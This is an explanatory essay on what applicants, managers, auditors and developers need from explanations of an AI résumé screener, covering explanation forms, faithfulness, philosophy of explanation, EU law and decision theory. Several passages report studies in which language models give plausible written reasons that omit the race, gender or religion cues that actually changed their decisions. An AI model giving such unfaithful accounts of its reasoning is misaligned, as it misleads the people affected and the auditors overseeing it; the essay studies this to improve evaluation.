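# Establishing what different users and tasks require of explanations of AI systems

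## Explanations of AI systems, the people who use them, and what makes one valid

An explanation of an AI system is information given to a person, for some purpose, about why the system behaves as it does. Researchers who build and test such explanations call their field explainable AI (XAI), and often use "interpretability" to mean much the same thing. Many systems are used without explanations. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give the example of postal code sorting, where long use has given people enough reason to trust the machines. They argue that explanations become necessary when nobody can fully specify what the system should do. For example, a company cannot list every way a hiring model might discriminate, so it cannot test for all of them, but an explanation may reveal one that the tests missed.

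### One rejection, four people asking why

Suppose a company advertises a bookkeeping job and has a language model screen the applications. The model gets each CV, the job requirements and the company's screening rules, and returns "pass" or "fail" with a few sentences of reasons. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) presents a design for such a screener, which records each assessment and any stated reasons for later review. The model returns "fail" for an applicant with six years' experience and an eighteen-month gap in her employment.

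She wants to know whether to appeal, and what to change before she applies elsewhere.

The hiring manager has to decide whether to accept the model's verdict or read the CV himself, and he is probably in a hurry. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) reports a workshop with 30 recruiters, HR professionals and policy makers, who said time pressure leaves little room for detailed reviews. One of them warned that showing the model's uncertainty could look like doubt about the candidate. The manager needs help catching mistakes, because people tend to follow the model's recommendations. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés alongside simulated models with racial preferences. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time.

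An outside auditor needs to know whether the model treats groups of applicants differently, and the differences may be too small to show in a handful of rejections. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen language models with paired résumés. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. The models from 2024 or later with complete gender data either favoured women by 0.18 to 5.80 points or showed no gap. A gap of two points means two people in every hundred applications, which nobody would notice by reading rejection letters. New York City already requires bias audits of the hiring tools its law covers, and notice to candidates (*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, 2026).

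The model's developer wants to find and correct any fault. If the model penalizes employment gaps, the cause could be the training data, the wording of the instructions or some association inside the model, and each needs a different fix.

Suppose the applicant, the manager, the auditor and the developer all get the same explanation: "She would have passed with a certificate in payroll software." The applicant can act on that, and the manager can consider whether the certificate matters for this job. The auditor learns almost nothing, since a fair model and a biased one could both produce the sentence, and the developer still does not know how the model came to favor the certificate. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest several ways tasks may differ in the explanations they require. Someone looking for bias needs the general pattern, while someone contesting a decision needs the reasons for that decision.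 A scientist may have days to study an explanation, while a nurse at the bedside may have a minute. Users also differ in expertise, and a specialist may prefer a larger and more sophisticated explanation to a simple one.

### The main forms of explanation

The same rejection can produce quite different-looking explanations.

| Form | What the recipient gets | For the rejected bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|
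| Feature attribution | A weight for each part of the input | "The employment gap counted most against her." |
| Counterfactual | A change to the input that would change the output | "With a gap of under six months she would have passed." |
| Similar example | A comparable case, or a typical member of a class | "The model also failed this earlier applicant, whose CV resembles hers." |
| Concept | An idea that people recognise, built up from the raw input | "The model rated her low on 'steady career'." |
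| The model's own written reasoning | Text in which the model gives its reasons | "Her recent experience does not meet the requirements." |
| Internal features | A description of activity inside the model | "A pattern that tracks gender was active, and damping it changes the verdict." |

Attribution methods such as LIME make many altered copies of an input, record how the output changes, and fit a simple model whose weights serve as the explanation. Counterfactual explanations are easier to act on, but Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, warn against reading them as statements about causes in the world. For example, a counterfactual may show that a payroll certificate would change a model's verdict on a bookkeeping applicant, but this doesn't mean that the certificate makes anyone a better bookkeeper.

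In *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, Stumpf, Teso and Daly match several of these forms to recipients in their own hiring case. They give counterfactuals to the applicant and feature relevance to the hiring manager and to watchdogs such as unions. The seminar's participants reached these matches by discussion, so the matches are informed guesses. People can also prefer different presentations. *Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems* (2024) reports that in a small set of interviews on job matching, candidates and recruiters strongly preferred text, while company representatives came to like graphs after spending some time with them.

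Internal features need a little more explaining. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had several language models screen résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender. Once the instructions included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an order to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. The researchers then looked inside the open models. They averaged the activations (the numbers a model computes between input and output) over texts about one group, did the same for the other group, and took the scaled difference as a direction *u* that tracks race or gender. While the model ran, they replaced each activation *v* with

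*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*

where ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is how far *v* extends along the direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. They did this for both directions at once. The model then had the same neutral value along them for every applicant, and the bias fell to below 2.5% in all cases and typically below 1%. A developer can use this kind of finding directly. For the applicant it is close to useless, at least until someone translates it.

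Written reasoning is the kind of explanation most people will see, because it takes almost no effort to produce and anyone can read it. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that it is not a sufficient explanation on its own, but can be all or part of one when other methods have validated it. They cite an analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined a lookup for "something near 36 plus something near 60" with features that calculate. When asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. They also had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on such reasoning. It found that 21.7% contained a method or safety argument that depended on the reasoning accurately describing how the model reached its answer.

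In hiring, the omissions look worse. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed, and found that its reasoning mentioned race or gender in none of them. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of themselves helped other models predict their behaviour, and for the best models corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also summarises research finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well, though screening a résumé is probably too easy for that to apply. The stated reasons may therefore carry information about the model's decisions in general and still leave out the one factor the auditor is looking for. Asking for reasons may also amplify bias in the decision itself, according to *Small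 Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on anonymised résumés.

### Three senses of "valid"

An explanation can be valid because it is true to the model, because its recipient understands it, or because it helps with the task. Explanations meet some of these criteria but not others more often than one might expect.

Faithfulness is the usual term for how accurately an explanation reflects what the system does to reach its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to a person. They suggest that a judge who relies on a prediction of reoffending may be in the worst position when the explanation for it is persuasive but false. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of loan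 applications that differed in one sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, the model rejected the first application and gave its debt-to-income ratio as the reason, but approved the second on the grounds that creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Either explanation would seem plausible to a reader who saw only that one. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses to pairs that received different decisions.

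Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular model, task or kind of input. They do not expect anyone to find a perfectly faithful one, because every explanation simplifies and so will go wrong on some inputs.

Stumpf and colleagues distinguish perceived understanding, which a questionnaire can capture, from actual understanding, which requires a test. Shymanski et al. (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, cite earlier research in which people who received insufficient explanations of single decisions, especially non-experts, believed they understood more than they did. The bookkeeper might read that her recent experience falls short and think she understands, but still guess wrong about which change to her CV would get her application through.

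Jacovi and Goldberg invent a case to show that an explanation can be useful without being true. A system highlights words in a text to explain its outputs. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users soon trust the outputs with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight is false as an explanation.

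In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) are stricter. They argue that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and that even a faithful one may be too technical to use. The two positions suit different recipients, so they conflict less than they seem to. The random highlights could serve the hiring manager well, because he only has to decide whether to trust the verdict. But the applicant would waste her time if she rewrote her CV around the highlighted words, and the developer would fix the wrong thing. Usefulness also depends on what a person means to do. Learning that she would have passed if she were ten years younger wouldn't help the applicant improve her CV, but it would help her greatly with an appeal. Theories of explanation offer reasons why validity should depend on purpose.

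### Requirement, criterion and measure

A requirement states what an explanation must do for a given group and task. For example, an explanation might have to enable the applicant to tell whether she has grounds for an appeal. A criterion is a property by which people judge explanations, such as faithfulness or compactness. A measure is a procedure that assigns a number to a criterion or an outcome. To measure faithfulness, a researcher might delete the employment gap from the CV, run the model again and record how much the score changes. To measure the outcome, the researcher might show the explanation to fifty rejected applicants and count how many correctly judge whether they have grounds for an appeal.

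The literature uses these words loosely. For example, Sokol and Flach's checklist lists fidelity and brevity under usability requirements, but they are criteria in the sense used here. Timo Speith told the Dagstuhl seminar that a preliminary review of 160 publications had found nearly 250 proposed properties, some of them the same property under different names. Measures also do not correspond one-to-one with criteria. In the review *Unifying VXAI (2025)*, a single metric can count towards several desired properties.

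A study can easily measure something other than what an explanation is required to do. In the hiring case of Stumpf and colleagues, explanations are supposed to help people assess whether the screener is fair. The proposed study would have participants look at different interfaces and fill in a questionnaire, measuring perceived fairness among other things. But an explanation that gives neutral-sounding reasons for biased decisions, like those Karvonen and Marks collected, could score very well on perceived fairness. A better test would use a screener with a known bias and count how many participants find it.

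### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort the ways of testing explanations by how close they come to real use.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing their real task. For example, recruiters would screen actual applications with and without the explanation, and researchers would count how many of the model's mistakes the recruiters caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding comparison with explanations that people write for one another. Such trials give strong evidence about the application tested, but they take time, money and the cooperation of busy professionals.

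Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people on a simplified task, so that more lay people can take part. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. For example, volunteers could read the bookkeeper's CV and an explanation and guess "pass" or "fail". In counterfactual simulation, participants also see the output and say what would have to change to get a different one. It is far from obvious that people who guess well would also catch a wrongful rejection, and Doshi-Velez and Kim list as an open problem which features of the real task a simplified one has to keep.

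Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal property of an explanation, such as the number of features it uses, to estimate its quality without involving people. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this mainly for kinds of explanation that studies with people have already validated, but also for immature methods and for cases where an experiment on people would be unethical. Researchers often skip the validation and never test their explanation methods with people.

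For usefulness, the three levels seem to form a ranking, with trials on real tasks at the top and formal measures as a less expensive substitute. For faithfulness, Jacovi and Goldberg argue almost the reverse, because people who need an explanation of a model do not already know how it works and so cannot judge whether the explanation is true to it. Better performance at a task does not establish faithfulness either, as the random highlights show. If recruiters caught more of the screener's mistakes in a trial, that would be good evidence for giving them the explanation, but the applicant would still not know whether she could rely on it in an appeal.

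## Theories of explanation and lists of stakeholder needs

Philosophers of science disagree about whether what counts as an explanation depends on the audience. In Carl Hempel's theory, published from 1948 on, it does not. He held that an explanation is an argument that uses general laws and the facts of the case to show that the event was to be expected. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* gives a well-known counterexample by Wesley Salmon. Butch is a man who takes birth control pills, and no man who takes them becomes pregnant, so Butch has not become pregnant. The premises are true and the logic is sound, but the pills are not the reason Butch isn't pregnant. Hempel replied that such arguments are merely useless, and that philosophical analysis cannot settle what is useful to whom. Most of his successors found this reply inadequate.

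### Explanations as answers to questions

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, brought the audience into the theory. He treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and he describes the question by three things:

*Q* = ⟨*P*, *X*, *R*⟩

Here *P* is the topic, the fact that someone wants explained. *X* is the contrast class, the set of alternatives they have in mind. *R* is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of reason counts. An answer has the form "*P*, in contrast to the rest of *X*, because *A*".

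When the bookkeeper asks why she failed, she may mean why she failed when a former colleague passed, or why she failed here when the same CV passed at another firm. Her employment gap could answer the first question only if the colleague has no such gap, and it can't answer the second because the other firm saw the same gap. The relevance relation can also vary. Van Fraassen points out that blood circulates because the heart pumps it, and also to bring oxygen to the tissues. Similarly, a developer who asks why gaps lower the score probably wants a cause in the training data, while the bookkeeper may want to know what the company hopes to achieve by it.

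Some questions need a correction instead of an answer. Every why-question presupposes that its topic is true and the alternatives are false. Suppose a bookkeeper asks why the model rejected her, when in fact the model passed her and the manager then turned her down. No explanation of the model will answer her question, and someone should tell her that its premise is false.

Van Fraassen judges an answer by how probable it is, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and how it compares with other answers. In the loan case from Arcuschin and colleagues, the reason given for rejecting one application was its debt-to-income ratio. That reason fails the second test because both applications had the same ratio, so it cannot favour rejection over approval.

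Comparison with other answers matters most to the auditor. Van Fraassen discusses a university that admitted a smaller share of women than of men, although each department admitted both at about the same rate, because women tended to apply to departments with lower admission rates. Once we know that Janet, a rejected applicant, applied to history, her being a woman adds nothing to the explanation. An auditor who finds a gender gap across all of a company's vacancies would have to check whether women tended to apply for the vacancies with lower acceptance rates. Van Fraassen says he has less confidence in this part of his theory, and he offers no formula for combining the tests.

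According to Sovrano and Vitali's *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (2021), another philosopher, Peter Achinstein, holds that people explain something when they speak intending to make it understandable, by getting the listener to know that what they say is a correct answer. The speaker may leave out whatever this listener already knows. Sovrano and Vitali conclude that filling in a template does not count as explaining. Achinstein also allows for "instructions", rules that an answer has to satisfy in a given setting, and Sovrano and Vitali note that these could come from the law.

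It is unclear what intention means when software writes the text. Sovrano and Vitali replace it with anticipating questions the user has not asked, which they can program. They tested this with more than 60 people on a credit approval system and a heart disease predictor. One tool showed all the information at once, one answered "how" and "why" questions, and one answered many more kinds and also let users type their own. People did better as the tools answered more questions, and the improvement was statistically significant. But the most capable tool differed from the "how" and "why" tool in two ways, so it is hard to tell how much the anticipation contributed.

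*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to each other. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, much as in van Fraassen's theory. They expect an explanation to give one or two causes out of a possibly endless number, and certain biases affect which ones they pick. Explaining is also social, since people adapt their explanations to what they think the listener believes. People find causes more satisfying than statistics. If the bookkeeper hears that most applicants with gaps fail, she will probably still want to know why.

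Miller complains that explainable AI researchers mostly follow their own intuitions about what a good explanation is, although the experts who know a model best are badly placed to judge what helps lay users. His survey concentrates on everyday explanations of particular events, so it suits the bookkeeper better than the auditor, who does need the statistics.

### How much a person's goal matters

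Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2015), in *Goals Affect the Perceived Quality of Explanations*, tested whether people judge explanations differently when they have different goals. The study had 412 participants. The researchers told one group that they would later make predictions about new items from causes, another from functions and another from categories. A control group had no such task. Participants then read descriptions of 16 invented organisms and objects, such as the glenta, a microorganism that rises to the ocean's surface during the day, and rated explanations from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good). Some explanations gave a mechanism (light-seeking receptors control the glenta's motion), some a function (rising helps it replenish its oxygen), some a category (it is a glenta, and glentas rise), and some were circular.

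In a second experiment, 496 other people played a museum assistant who had to work out causes, functions or groupings. This time the question spelled out the contrast ("as opposed to not rising"), so that the goal could not simply lead people to read a different contrast class into it. The mean ratings for two of the goals were:

| Explanation | Experiment 1, causes | Experiment 1, functions | Experiment 2, causes | Experiment 2, functions |
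|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | 7.44 | 6.64 | 7.29 | 6.19 |
| Function | 6.57 | 7.49 | 6.90 | 7.52 |
| Circular | 1.85 | 1.97 | 2.13 | 1.99 |

People rated an explanation higher when it suited their goal, usually by somewhat less than a point. Explanations by category also got higher ratings when they suited the goal in the first experiment, but the difference was not significant in the second. The kind of explanation affected ratings far more than its fit with the goal. In the first experiment, partial eta squared, a measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.77 for the kind of explanation and 0.04 for its interaction with the goal. Circular explanations got low ratings whatever the goal.

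The journal version, *Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations* (2017), adds a third experiment, with 246 people, that separated the effect of usefulness from that of attention. In a guessing game, some participants learned that causes were the better clue and others that functions were. A shopping game drew attention to causes or functions without making them useful. Participants rated explanations by mechanism 7.97 on average when causes had been the useful clue and 6.78 when functions had been. Drawing attention to causes did not raise these ratings (6.57, against 6.70 when attention was drawn to functions). Ratings of explanations by function hardly changed in either game.

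These ratings come from people who had just learned about an imaginary creature, and nobody measured whether the explanations they preferred led to better predictions. The experiments support van Fraassen's idea that purpose affects what counts as a good answer, even when the contrast class is fixed. They also suggest that some requirements, such as not being circular, hold for nearly everyone. The small effects may understate how much purpose matters in hiring, because a developer and an applicant differ in much more than which question they expect next.

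### Does correctness depend on the audience?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues put correctness first in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024). They want researchers to define each problem formally, so that whether an explanation is correct does not depend on what its audience thinks of it. They don't trust human judgement as the only test, because experts may reject a correct explanation when a model relies on a real pattern they don't know about. People can also feel they understand an incorrect explanation.

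Their main evidence concerns suppressor variables, which help a model predict something although they carry no information about it themselves. Their simplest example is easy to put in terms of hiring. Suppose a typing test uses a keyboard that suits larger hands, and so takes 10 points off every woman's score. Call the applicant's skill *Y*, the deduction *X*₂ and the test score *X*₁, and suppose that skill does not differ by gender. Then

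*X*₁ = *Y* − *X*₂

and the best model adds the two inputs together, *X*₁ + *X*₂ = *Y*. A woman whose skill is 70 scores 60 on the test, and the model rates her at 70, the same as an equally skilled man. An attribution method that reads off the model's weights would give the gender adjustment as much importance as the test. An auditor could take that for discrimination and have the adjustment removed, and from then on every woman would lose 10 points.

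In another of their examples, two features have correlated noise and only the first is related to the target. If the noise has correlation *c* and standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂, the best linear model gives the second feature −*cs*₁/*s*₂ times the weight of the first. With a correlation of 0.8 and a noise standard deviation twice as large in the first feature, the second gets 1.6 times the weight of the first, with the opposite sign.

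Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum condition, the statistical association property, which requires any feature that a method marks as important to be statistically associated with what the model predicts. LIME, counterfactual explanations and common versions of SHAP (another attribution method) do not meet it. Testing whether the model gets worse without a feature does not expose the problem, because removing a suppressor also makes the model worse.

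But the attribution in the typing example is correct for a developer who wants to know which inputs the model uses, so as to drop the others, because the model does use gender. The same numbers are misleading for the auditor, who wants to know whether gender unduly affects the verdict. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that no single explanation can serve a regulator, a physician and a developer, and that there can be several notions of correctness depending on what information people request.

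Most of the conflict therefore disappears once someone states the question in full. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, objective theories are compatible with people's interests determining what they want explained. These theories would face a problem only if interests still determined whether a given fact explains it after someone had fully specified the question. *Notes to 20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* adds that an apparent dependence on context sometimes disappears when the context is written into the question. For example, "Which change that she could make within six months would have turned this verdict into a pass?" reflects one applicant's interests, but whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on who is asking.

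Each view has a weakness that the other can help correct. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen puts almost no limits on the relevance relation, so that the position of the stars could explain a death to anyone who accepts "astral influence". He can reply that accepted science rules this out, but a company that explains its own rejections has more freedom. It could count any listed requirement the applicant did not fully meet as the relevant reason, and nearly every applicant has one. A formal definition can prevent this by requiring that the reason made a difference to the verdict. Haufe and colleagues, in turn, concede that no proof can show that a formal definition captures what a stakeholder wanted to know. They recommend working this out with the people concerned, through interviews, questionnaires and panels.

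There is still disagreement about whether correctness takes priority over being understandable. Haufe and colleagues want explanations to suit human cognition, but they treat this as a secondary quality to improve once a method is correct. On the pragmatic view, an answer that the recipient cannot follow fails as an explanation. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) requires both in its definition. The information must be provably correct and must measurably help a representative of a target group understand something, in a given context and for a given goal. This is a high standard, because hardly anyone can prove much about why a large language model rejected a CV, and understanding has to be measured for each group and goal.

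### Dividing the stakeholders

Tomsett and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, divide people by their role in relation to the system: creators, operators, executors (who use the output to make decisions), decision-subjects, data-subjects and examiners. The developer, manager, bookkeeper and auditor all fit these roles, as do people the hiring example left out, such as the recruiter who types in the screening rules and the past applicants whose CVs may be in the training data. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, found three roles among people who work on models in industry: builders, breakers and consumers. A division that starts from a company's own staff can easily overlook people outside the company, including those it rejects.

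A person's role is a poor guide to which explanations they can use, because a rejected applicant might be a machine learning engineer. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh et al., 2021) therefore describes people by their knowledge and their objectives. Knowledge may be formal, practical or personal, and it may concern machine learning, the subject matter or the wider setting. Objectives range from long-term goals to immediate tasks. The bookkeeper may know nothing about machine learning, but she knows why she has an eighteen-month gap in her work history. If an explanation shows that the model counted parental leave as unemployment, she can spot an error that the developer can't.

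Langer and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence?*, start from what users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators each want, such as fairness or usability. In their model, an explanation gives people information that may help them understand the system, and that understanding may help satisfy what they want. They also distinguish between having a fair system and being able to tell whether it is fair. An explanation can help an auditor tell whether a system is fair, but somebody has to change an unfair system to make it fair.

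The list of roles is mainly useful for checking that the requirements leave nobody out. Suresh and colleagues help in choosing an explanation's form and level of detail. Langer and colleagues come closest to stating a requirement, because they name an outcome that one could look for, though a term like "fairness" still has to be defined much more precisely before anyone can measure it.

### Putting the wants in order

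Zhang, Wang and Hermanns (2026), in *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI*, think that lists of desired properties mislead researchers by presenting every item as independent and equally urgent. They sort each property in three ways:

- **Target**: what has to have the property. It may be the AI system, the explanation method, the explanation itself, the person or an institution.
- **Function**: whether the property serves knowledge, action, protection, people's experience or moral and legal justification.
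- **Justification**: whether it rests on technical facts, on usefulness for some end, on ethical values, or on higher rules that settle conflicts between values.

Sorting by target prevents some mistakes. For example, fairness is a property of the screener, so a company cannot fix an unfair screener by redesigning the page that explains it.

They then draw an arrow from one property to another when people need the first before they can meaningfully pursue the second. One of their two worked cases is a mandatory audit before a system goes on the market. For the auditor of the hiring model, a chain of these arrows could run backwards from legal compliance.

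To find the screener compliant, the auditor has to establish that it is fair, which requires a definition of fairness. Under predictive parity, applicants who pass are equally likely to be suitable whatever their group. Under equalized odds, suitable applicants pass at the same rate in every group, and so do unsuitable ones. A screener generally cannot satisfy both when the groups contain different shares of suitable applicants, so a regulator has to decide which definition applies. To judge fairness from explanations, the auditor must be able to discover from them how the model treats each group. The explanations must therefore be faithful to the model, because the auditor would learn something false about it from a false explanation.

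If the auditor relies on the model's written reasons, the explanation fails on faithfulness, and clearer writing would not help. Those reasons can leave out race and gender even when these attributes changed the decision, as in the résumés that Karvonen and Marks examined. Zhang and colleagues think researchers can already define and measure faithfulness and bias detection, while regulators have yet to settle the minimum that would satisfy the law.

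The chain is too strict in one place. An auditor with access to the screener can submit paired résumés that differ only in gender and measure the gap without any explanation, as *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* did. Explanations then help the auditor find the cause. An arrow in Zhang and colleagues' other case, on human oversight, is harder to defend, because it makes the robustness of the AI system depend on the robustness of the explanation method. The quality of a screener's explanations doesn't affect whether it copes with unusual résumés, but it may affect whether the overseer knows, a distinction Langer and colleagues draw. Zhang and colleagues say that the graphs reflect their own judgement, that other experts might draw them differently, and that nobody has tested them on a large scale.

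### Requirements set by law

Legal requirements for explanations apply even if studies find that people prefer something else. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions about them. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice clarified this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual.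 If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on each side.

The ruling therefore requires an explanation that is both faithful and understandable. A friendly letter with invented reasons would be unlawful wherever this right applies, even if every applicant in a survey preferred it.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act goes further in one respect, since it also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act lists tools that screen job applications as high-risk, so the bookkeeper would have this right even if the manager made the final choice, unless other EU law already gave it to her. The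 Act also provides for the manager. As Haufe and colleagues note, organisations that use high-risk systems must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review (July 2026) in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date applies to uses such as hiring. It is less clear whether the delay applies to Article 86. The article is in a separate chapter on enforcement and remedies, but it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and the rules for classing them are in the same chapter as the postponed duties. The bookkeeper can probably rely on Article 86 from December 2027, but a claim before then might fail.

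### What theory leaves open

Suppose the company wants to meet all of these demands and has two faithful, readable explanations to choose from, a counterfactual and a short list of the features that counted most. No theory of explanation predicts which one would help more applicants judge correctly whether they have grounds for an appeal. The company also can't work out from a dependency graph whether the feature list would help the manager catch ten more of every hundred wrongful rejections, make no difference, or lead the manager to trust the model more and catch fewer. Decision theory can set an upper limit on the gain, and surveys can collect ratings of criteria in different contexts, but someone has to test the explanations with people to measure how large the actual gain is and who gets it.

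## Decision theory: how much an explanation could help and how much it does

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025, revised 2026) measure an explanation by how much it improves someone's decisions. Their framework borrows from statistical decision theory, where a decision problem has four parts. The state is a fact unknown to the decision-maker. The actions are the available options. The utility *u*(*a*, *s*) is the score for taking action *a* when the state is *s*. The signal is everything the decision-maker can see before choosing.

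For the hiring manager, the state is whether an applicant would do the job well, and the actions are to interview or to reject. The simplest utility function gives 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. The signal is the CV, the model's prediction and perhaps an explanation.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman then imagine an ideal reasoner who knows how often each combination of signal and state occurs, updates by Bayes' rule and always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Even this reasoner makes mistakes, because two applicants with identical CVs may turn out differently. With a signal *V*, the ideal reasoner's expected score is

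*R*(*V*) = E[ max*ₐ* E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *V*] ]

The baseline *R*(∅) is the score with no signal, when the best one can do is take the same action every time. The benchmark *R*(*X*) is the score with the inputs *X*, such as the CVs.

### Three values of an explanation

Suppose 30 of every 100 applicants are suitable. Someone who rejects everybody is right 70 times, so the baseline is 0.70. Suppose also that the ideal reasoner scores 0.90 from the CVs, and that managers score an average of *B*₀ = 0.75 without the explanation and *B*₁ = 0.80 with it. *H* denotes the decisions managers make without the explanation.

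| Value | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | *R*(*X*) − *R*(∅) | 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 |
| Human-complementary | *R*(*H*, *X*) − *R*(*H*) | 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15 |
| Behavioural | *B*₁ − *B*₀ | 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05 |

The theoretical value is the most anyone could gain from the information in the CVs. The human-complementary value is the part of that gain that managers' decisions don't already reflect. The behavioural value is the improvement the explanation actually causes, which a randomised experiment can estimate.

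The explanation in this example produces five more correct decisions per hundred applications, a third of the possible improvement. The company could try a better design or train its managers to use the explanation. If the ideal reasoner had scored 0.77, no explanation could have added more than 0.02 to the managers' score, and the company could have skipped the experiment.

The complementary value depends on the information in people's decisions, which their scores don't always reflect. Suppose the managers interview 25 applicants, of whom 15 are suitable, and reject 75, of whom 60 are unsuitable. An ideal reasoner who saw only these decisions would copy them and also score 0.75. But if the managers interviewed 45 people, of whom only 20 were suitable, they would score 0.65, and the ideal reasoner would do better by rejecting everyone, making *R*(*H*) 0.70. The example assumes that managers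 know nothing relevant beyond the CV. If they had met the applicants, *R*(*H*, *X*) could be above 0.90.

The behavioural value can be negative if the explanation misleads people. It can also exceed the theoretical value, because some people start below the baseline. Managers who went from 0.60 to 0.85 would gain 0.25 on a task with a theoretical value of 0.20.

In the house-price example from the 2025 version of the framework, knowing a house's age, number of bedrooms and building material reduces the ideal reasoner's average error by 24.2 percentage points compared with knowing only how prices are distributed. If the ideal reasoner already has people's estimates, the same facts reduce it by only 9 points. The estimates already contain most of what the facts reveal, so an explanation that helps people use those facts can add much less than the first figure suggests.

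There is some evidence that complementary information matters in practice. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which crowdworkers made decisions with and without AI models. People improved more with a model that had more information to add to their own judgement. They also improved more when they saw, alongside ordinary SHAP scores, a version that shows which features make the prediction informative beyond what people already take into account.

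### Why the ideal reasoner learns nothing from the explanation

One might expect a better explanation method to raise the benchmark. For most methods, it cannot. Let *x* be the CV, *ŷ* the model's verdict and *z* the explanation, and suppose a fixed procedure computes the explanation from the other two:

*z* = *E*(*x*, *ŷ*)

Take any rule for making decisions from *x*, *ŷ* and *z*. Wherever the rule mentions *z*, put *E*(*x*, *ŷ*) in its place. The new rule gives the same decision in every case, but it no longer needs the explanation. So the best rule with the explanation cannot beat the best rule without it. It cannot do worse either, because the ideal reasoner is free to ignore the explanation. Therefore

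*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*)

The same step removes the verdict, since the model computes it from the CV. This is why the formula for the theoretical value doesn't include the explanation. Hullman points out in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that the upper limit is therefore a property of the task. A heatmap, a list of similar applicants and a counterfactual all have the same limit.

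Guo, Ustun and Hullman derive the result from a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. Blackwell compared signals with "garbled" versions of themselves. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) describes garbling as adding noise to a signal, which can never raise the expected utility of someone who reasons by Bayes' rule, whatever the decision. An explanation is a garbling of the input and output it comes from. The theorem also covers methods with a random element, such as LIME, as long as the randomness is unrelated to whether the applicant is suitable.

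### The argument for observing people

If an explanation of this kind is worth nothing to an ideal reasoner, it can help real people only by making up for shortcomings in their reasoning. Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe some of these shortcomings. A manager may skim a CV and miss the line about payroll, in which case highlighting it helps. Another may read everything but weigh it badly, and can use the explanation to check whether the model's reasons match what he knows about bookkeeping. A third who knows nothing about bookkeeping or the model's record can't judge the highlighted words and needs something more direct, such as the probability that the verdict is right.

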